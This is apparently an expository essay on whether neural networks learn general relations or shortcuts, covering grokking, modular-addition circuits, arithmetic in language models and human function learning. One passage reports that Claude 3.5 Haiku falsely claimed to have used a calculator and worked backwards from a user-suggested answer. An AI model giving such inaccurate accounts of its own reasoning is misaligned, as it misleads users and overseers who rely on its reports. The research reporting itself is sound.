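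A learner that has learned the relation therefore only needs to apply it to values that its machinery can handle. An experimenter can find out whether the machinery or the rule caused a failure by checking what the limit depends on. A calculator's limit depends on its display, but in many of the experiments with networks, the limit depended on the training examples. The game-playing agent that trained on numbers from 5 to 12 stopped at 12, and the Neural GPUs that trained on carries of up to 20 places usually failed at 30. If the same design reaches further after training on a wider range, the examples set the limit, and the comparison with a calculator does little to excuse the failure.

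This check is less decisive when the machinery is itself learned. Jelassi and colleagues' transformers had room for 20 digits but never added in the sixth place during training. Those with absolute position codes may have had no rule for that place, or they may have had the rule but no trained position code through which to apply it. Their scores fit both explanations. He and Wu could separate the two in their own system because installing larger cycles after training extended its range without new learning. Few networks have parts that an experimenter can replace so easily.

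### What else changes with the values

A network can represent larger numbers differently from smaller ones. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) examines how GPT-J, a language model from 2021, represents the whole numbers from 0 to 360. It reports a sharp break at 100, which suggests that the model represents three-digit numbers differently from shorter ones. A test that moves from two-digit to three-digit numbers would therefore change how the model represents the numbers as well as their values.

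Normalization can have a similar effect. Many networks rescale the activity of their units using a mean and standard deviation stored during training. If the training values are spread evenly from 10 to 40, their mean is 25 and their standard deviation about 8.7, so after rescaling they lie between −1.7 and 1.7. A test value of 90 becomes 7.5, far larger than anything the later layers received in training. If the experimenter instead recalculates the mean and standard deviation from the test values, the numbers from 90 to 120 are rescaled to the same values as those from 10 to 40, and the network receives the same input whether the correct answer is 93 or 13.

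A test can also require a new answer format. A network with one output unit for each answer from 0 to 18 cannot output 25, regardless of what it has computed internally.

If every failure outside the training range is blamed on the number encoding, the normalization or the output, no score can count against a network. "Three more than" holds between 93 and 90 as well as between 23 and 20, so a rule that works only from 10 to 40 is a different rule. Correct answers on that interval give no reason to credit the network with x + 3 in particular, because many other rules also fit them. On this view, the encoding is part of what the network had to learn, and a network whose encoding breaks down above 40 has learned a relation among 31 items rather than among numbers in general.

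This reply is convincing as long as scores are the only evidence. But people credit a calculator with addition because they know its circuit performs the same operation at every digit position and would continue to do so with a longer display. To make the same case for a network, researchers have to examine how it computes its answers.

### Passing without the relation

Passing a test does not establish that a network has learned the relation, because networks that have not learned it may pass too. For example, networks have solved RAVEN puzzles by finding the most common features among the candidate answers, and transformers have added nine-digit numbers modulo 100 while ignoring all but the last few digits.

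In other cases, the relation comes from the form of the model. In *Emergent neural dynamics and geometry for generalization in a transitive inference task*, Kay, Biderman and colleagues (2024) trained networks on an ordering of seven arbitrary items, A to G. The networks learned only which of two neighbours, such as A and B, ranks higher, and then had to judge pairs such as B and E. Logistic regression, one of the simplest statistical models, judged all new pairs correctly in all 100 runs. It learns a weight for each item in each position and adds the two weights that apply. Training on neighbours pushes these weights into an order from A to G. The model then ranks B above E because numbers are themselves ordered, so it did not have to learn that "higher than" carries over from pair to pair.

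Recurrent networks, which received the items one at a time and had to remember the first, were less reliable. Kay's group trained 200 networks in each of ten versions, and all 2,000 answered every training pair correctly. Depending on the version, between 65 and all 200 also answered every new pair correctly. The fewest did so when the starting weights were large, nothing penalized strong weights or activity, and only the recurrent connections could change. Even networks that generalized perfectly differed in other ways, such as whether they responded faster when an item from the end of the order came first or second, so response times can distinguish between solutions that produce the same answers. People who took the test did not behave like the networks that used what Kay and colleagues considered an intuitive solution.

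### Modular addition from the inside

Modular addition is the best-understood example of a network moving from memorizing to calculating. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on part of an operation's table and tested them on the rest. Each number was a separate symbol that did not show its digits or size. With half of the table for division modulo 97, a network was almost perfect on its training examples within 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalizing before step 100,000, and became almost perfect on the other half only after nearly a million steps. The researchers called this late improvement grokking.

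An experimenter who had stopped at step 50,000 would have concluded that the network could only memorize. That conclusion would have been right for some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, on which networks never generalized within 100,000 steps, even when they trained on 95% of the table.

The symbols also don't determine which relation the network learns. Power and colleagues point out that multiplication modulo a prime p, excluding zero, has the same table as addition modulo p − 1 with the symbols renamed. For p = 5, the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 3 are the remainders of 2⁰, 2¹, 2² and 2³ after division by 5. Multiplying 4 by 3 gives 12, which leaves a remainder of 2. Adding their exponents, 2 and 3, gives 5, which leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 4, and 2¹ is also 2. A network that completes this table has learned its structure, but its training doesn't determine whether that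 structure is addition or multiplication.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how one such network calculates. It was a one-layer transformer that added modulo 113. It received each number in a one-hot code and trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network turns each number into an angle, so that adding two numbers means adding two rotations. It then gives every possible answer c a score built from terms of the form

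cos(w(a + b − c)), with w = 2πk/113

Each term is largest when c is the correct sum. The whole number k is the frequency, or how many cycles the wave completes as a number runs from 0 to 112. The network relied on five frequencies, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

The network needs several waves because a single wave hardly distinguishes some wrong answers from the correct one. At k = 14, an answer that is too large by 8 gets 0.998, almost the same as the 1 for the correct answer. At k = 35, the same wrong answer gets −0.99. If all five waves count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the wrong one scores about 1.4.

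To confirm this account, Nanda's group removed frequencies from the network's output. Removing any of the five frequencies made its predictions clearly worse. Removing everything except these five reduced the prediction error by 70%, so the other components had only been adding noise.

They then followed the mechanism through training. At each stage they removed the five frequencies and measured the error on the training examples. Removing the frequencies raises the error only a little if the network has memorised its examples, but a lot if it depends on the waves. This effect began to grow after about 1,400 passes through the training data, but accuracy on new pairs improved suddenly only after about 9,400. So the network failed the test for thousands of passes while the right mechanism was forming. The test score improved once training had removed the memorised answers that interfered.

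This is a serious problem for the argument from failure, but the success has limits too. Nanda and colleagues held out pairs at random, so almost every number appeared many times in training. The network has no unit for the number 113, and it outputs 7 for 60 + 60. Its rule is general within a closed set of numbers, and there are no numbers outside that set on which to test it. The waves resemble the grid code that Mondal and colleagues supplied to their networks, but this network learned them in training.

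Other networks solve the same task differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that simple feedforward networks used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, far more than one-layer transformers did. It also notes that changing the training settings led to different circuits. Its title nevertheless claims that a single abstract algorithm underlies these circuits. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) studies two-layer feedforward networks and explains how training reliably produces such waves from random starting weights. Identical scores can thus come from mechanisms that look different in detail, and researchers have to decide which differences matter.

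### Parts of a network that track roles

For the identity patterns ABA and ABB, the question is whether a network represents an item's role separately from the item. To test this, Yang and colleagues traced the steps by which Llama3-70B, an open language model, continues such patterns. They gave it two complete examples made of random English words and the start of a third, and it completed the third correctly 95% of the time.

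They then compared pairs of examples such as "dog cat dog" and "cat dog dog". Both end in "dog", but the final "dog" repeats the first word in one example and the second word in the other. Using a method called activation patching, the researchers copied the output of single attention heads, the parallel units of the attention mechanism, from the model's run on one example into its run on the other. If the model then follows the pattern of the example the output came from, that output must have carried the word's role, because the word itself was the same in both.

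A small share of the heads had this effect. As the researchers switched off the most important ones, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero, while in a control they had to switch off almost all heads to get the same drop. Simple copying does not explain the result, because ordinary induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of a word and predict whatever followed it, were largely different from the heads that predicted the next role. But the outputs of these heads also retained some information about the particular words, so Yang and colleagues describe the mechanism as only approximately symbolic.

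Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, found networks that pass the usual test almost without such a mechanism. They trained transformers from scratch on ABA and ABB sequences, with one complete example and the first two items of another in each problem. They averaged a network's activity at the third item of the example, once for each pattern. In a new ABA problem, they then replaced one average with the other:

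new activity = old activity − ABA average + ABB average

If the network now answers as if the pattern were ABB, its answer depends on a representation of the pattern that is the same for all items. The flip rate is the share of problems in which the network answers this way.

With 500 or more different items in training, the flip rate was close to 100%. With 100 items it was only 5%, even though these networks also solved new problems. Li and Webb attribute these networks' success to simple statistics of the items. Training on ten patterns instead of two raised the flip rate to 95%. Continuing to train on two patterns long after the networks had succeeded also raised it sharply, much as in grokking.

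In one training set, half of the items appeared only as A and half only as B, so a network could recognise the pattern from the third item alone, without comparing it to the others. In a harder test, the researchers swapped the two groups. Networks with 100-item vocabularies failed, which showed that they had relied on this shortcut, whereas those with large vocabularies passed.

A low flip rate may not prove that a network lacks the rule. The flip rate fell from 98% to almost zero as the share of items with a fixed role rose from none to all. The networks in that comparison must have had more than 100 items, since the flip rate with 100 was low from the start. Some may therefore have passed the test with exchanged roles despite a flip rate near zero.

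Li and Webb conclude that varied data matter more than the network's design. Even a feedforward network without attention reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs, although it needed about twice as many training steps as a transformer. This is consistent with the theorem that fully connected networks fail on unseen symbols, because every test item had occurred in training and, unlike the networks in the theorem, this network used the same embedding for an item at every position.

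### How language models add

Language models could add by following a procedure, by recalling sums or by something in between. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) traced how Llama3-8B answers problems such as 226 − 68. For each operation, about 200 units in each of the later layers (1.5% of the layer's units) were enough to account for most of the model's correct answers. They matched 91% of these units to simple patterns. For example, one unit became active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and others responded when the first number was even.

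Several such patterns together can single out an answer. Suppose one unit favours results from 150 to 180, another favours results ending in 8, and a third favours results with a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158, 168 and 178 fit the first two patterns, and of these only 158, the correct answer, fits the third.

When Nikankin's group switched off all the units for one pattern, accuracy fell more on problems that fitted the pattern than on others, dropping by an average of 29 points from 95%. They concluded that the model uses a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised sums. In a similar model, Pythia-6.9B, this mechanism was already the main one at the earliest stage of training they examined. It developed gradually from there, with no sign of the late change seen in modular addition.

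A mechanism like this would explain why a model adds well within a range and badly beyond it. A unit for results between 150 and 180 doesn't help produce 1,588, although a unit for results ending in 8 still could. Nikankin and colleagues note that their models read each number up to some limit as a single symbol, and that models that read one digit at a time might work differently.

Kantamneni and Tegmark found more order in three models of similar size, including GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. On all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, the models scored between 77.2% and 98.0%. Each number a was well described by nine quantities:

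a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The pairs of sines and cosines place the number on four circles, and the first quantity places it on a line, so together they form a kind of helix. When the researchers replaced GPT-J's own representation with this helix, the helix had about 86% of the effect of the full representation. A polynomial approximation of the same size had 37%. GPT-J's attention heads bring together the helices of the two numbers being added, the middle layers build the helix of the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. How the model combines the two helices remains unknown.

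All four circles repeat after 100, so they represent 37 and 137 identically. Only the line distinguishes the two numbers, and Kantamneni and Tegmark report preliminary evidence that GPT-J's linear representation is too noisy for accurate addition on its own. A model that adds mainly by rotation could therefore get the last two digits of a large sum right but the earlier digits wrong.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A unit that responds to even results can take its input from the circle with a period of 2, and one that responds to a range of results can take its input from the line or the circle with the longest period. Units that seem to follow separate rules may therefore be part of a common code at the level of whole layers. Kantamneni and Tegmark also allow that rotation may be only one of several methods a model uses.

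Anthropic found another partial rule in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. According to a review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, one component of the model becomes active when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9, and it makes answers ending in 5 more likely. It acts like one entry in a table of a hundred pairs of final digits. The entry is memorised, but in principle it applies to 1,006 + 2,009 as well as to 36 + 59, so a mechanism can combine memorised parts with a general rule for using them.

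A model's own explanation is weak evidence of how it reached an answer. In the same study, which Anthropic published in its Transformer Circuits Thread, Claude 3.5 Haiku claimed to have used a calculator to find the cosine of 23,423, although it had none. The researchers found no sign of a real calculation, though their method could have missed one. When the user suggested a final result, the model worked backwards from it to an intermediate value that would produce it. For the square root of 0.64, the model did calculate the answer it gave.

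Small models trained only on arithmetic can be easier to understand. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained an accurate model for six-digit addition and worked out its algorithm. They then copied its weights into a larger model and trained that model mainly on subtraction. The larger model used the copied parts for both operations, which is better evidence of a reusable procedure than a high score on addition alone, but doesn't show how the model would handle seven-digit numbers.

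### People on the same test

By the standard of the argument from failure, people have not learned many relations either. In the study by DeLosh and colleagues, only some of the students learned the linear function described earlier. Others learned an exponential function, which rises more and more slowly, or a quadratic one:

y = 210 − (x − 50)²/12

In the training range of 30 to 70, the correct answers for the quadratic function lie between 177 and 210. At 90 the correct answer is 77, far below anything the students had seen. A learner that continued in a straight line from the edge of the training range would answer about 110.

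As with the linear function, the students got the general shape right but made systematic errors, and they differed from one another, especially on the quadratic function. Whether they trained on 8, 20 or 50 different values made no difference to their learning or their later test results. DeLosh and colleagues based the straight-line extension in their model on an earlier study, in which people's forecasts of exponentially changing pollution were close to linear. Networks with ReLU units make the same kind of error beyond their training data, and researchers treat the networks' error as a failure to learn the function.

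Later work supports the same conclusion. In *Interaction between prior knowledge and type of nonlinear relationship on function learning*, a doctoral thesis, people tended to fall back on prior knowledge when they extrapolated, even after they had learned the training function very well. Seow reports preliminary evidence that some people discover the rule abruptly rather than gradually. The title of *Extrapolation accuracy underestimates rule learning* (2021) is the objection to the argument from failure, stated as a claim about people.

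Comparisons between people and networks are often unfair to networks. Researchers may count a person who gets the shape roughly right as extrapolating, but mark a network wrong for the same answer. The students also had help that a network usually lacks. Throughout training, they saw scales from 0 to 100 for the amount and 0 to 250 for the answer, so they knew that values larger than those in the training examples were possible. They had also seen many straight lines and curves before, while most of the networks started from random weights.

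Asking people to estimate the length of a bar can be unfair to them too, because it is a poor test of whether they can follow a rule they know. Adults who know the rule "add three" still follow it at 90 or at 90,000. They make mistakes in long sums, but these tend to disappear when they can use paper and check their work, which suggests that the mistakes come from limited memory and attention. A network's mistakes should be judged the same way if they also disappear when it can write out intermediate steps. This happens with some networks, such as the transformers of Cho and colleagues, which could add more numbers once they wrote down running totals and had suitable position codes. If a network still fails with every intermediate step written out, limited memory is a much less likely explanation.

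### Controls for tests of relations

Each alternative explanation of a score calls for its own control:

| Result | Alternative explanation | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | the network cannot read the new values or produce the new answers | train it to copy the same values |
| Failure | fixed machinery sets the limit | widen the training range and see whether the limit moves |
| Failure | training ended too early, or the seed was unlucky | train longer and report every seed |
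| Success | the candidates give the answer away | train a network on the candidates alone |
| Success | a shortcut works on typical problems | choose problems on which it gives a different answer |
| Success | a built-in component supplies the relation | remove it and train the network again |

Suppose a network learns "three more than" on the numbers 10 to 40 and then answers 43 for 90. If it has also learned to copy all numbers up to 200, it can evidently read 90 and write 93, so its error is in applying the relation. Marcus used this control when he trained a network to copy all binary numbers but to reverse only even ones. His reversal experiment is therefore stronger evidence than his copying experiment, in which the last input unit was never on during training.

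The copying task may also change what the network learns about addition. The transformers in *Extrapolation by Association* could add longer numbers after practising related tasks at those lengths. The experimenter should therefore compare networks trained with and without the copying task. If only the networks trained with it succeed at "three more than", the others may have lacked either a usable code for large numbers or experience with a related rule. Copying numbers that have no regular relation to each other, such as arbitrary labels, would help distinguish these explanations.

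For a successful network, a few well-chosen problems can be more informative than thousands of random ones. The Neural GPU failed on problems with long carries, and the networks with 100 items failed when roles were exchanged. In both cases, the experimenters suspected a particular shortcut and looked for problems on which it would fail. A test can exclude only the shortcuts that someone has thought of, so evidence from inside the network is valuable even when the score is perfect.

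Activation patching could also help explain failures, though Yang's group and Kantamneni and Tegmark applied it only to problems their models solved. Researchers who know how a network represents numbers inside its training range can calculate how the same code would represent 90, and substitute that representation for the network's own. If the network then outputs 93, its rule extends to 90 and the error came from its code for 90. If it still outputs 43, the error comes from the rule or from the way the network produces its output, and the copying task can show whether it is able to produce 93.
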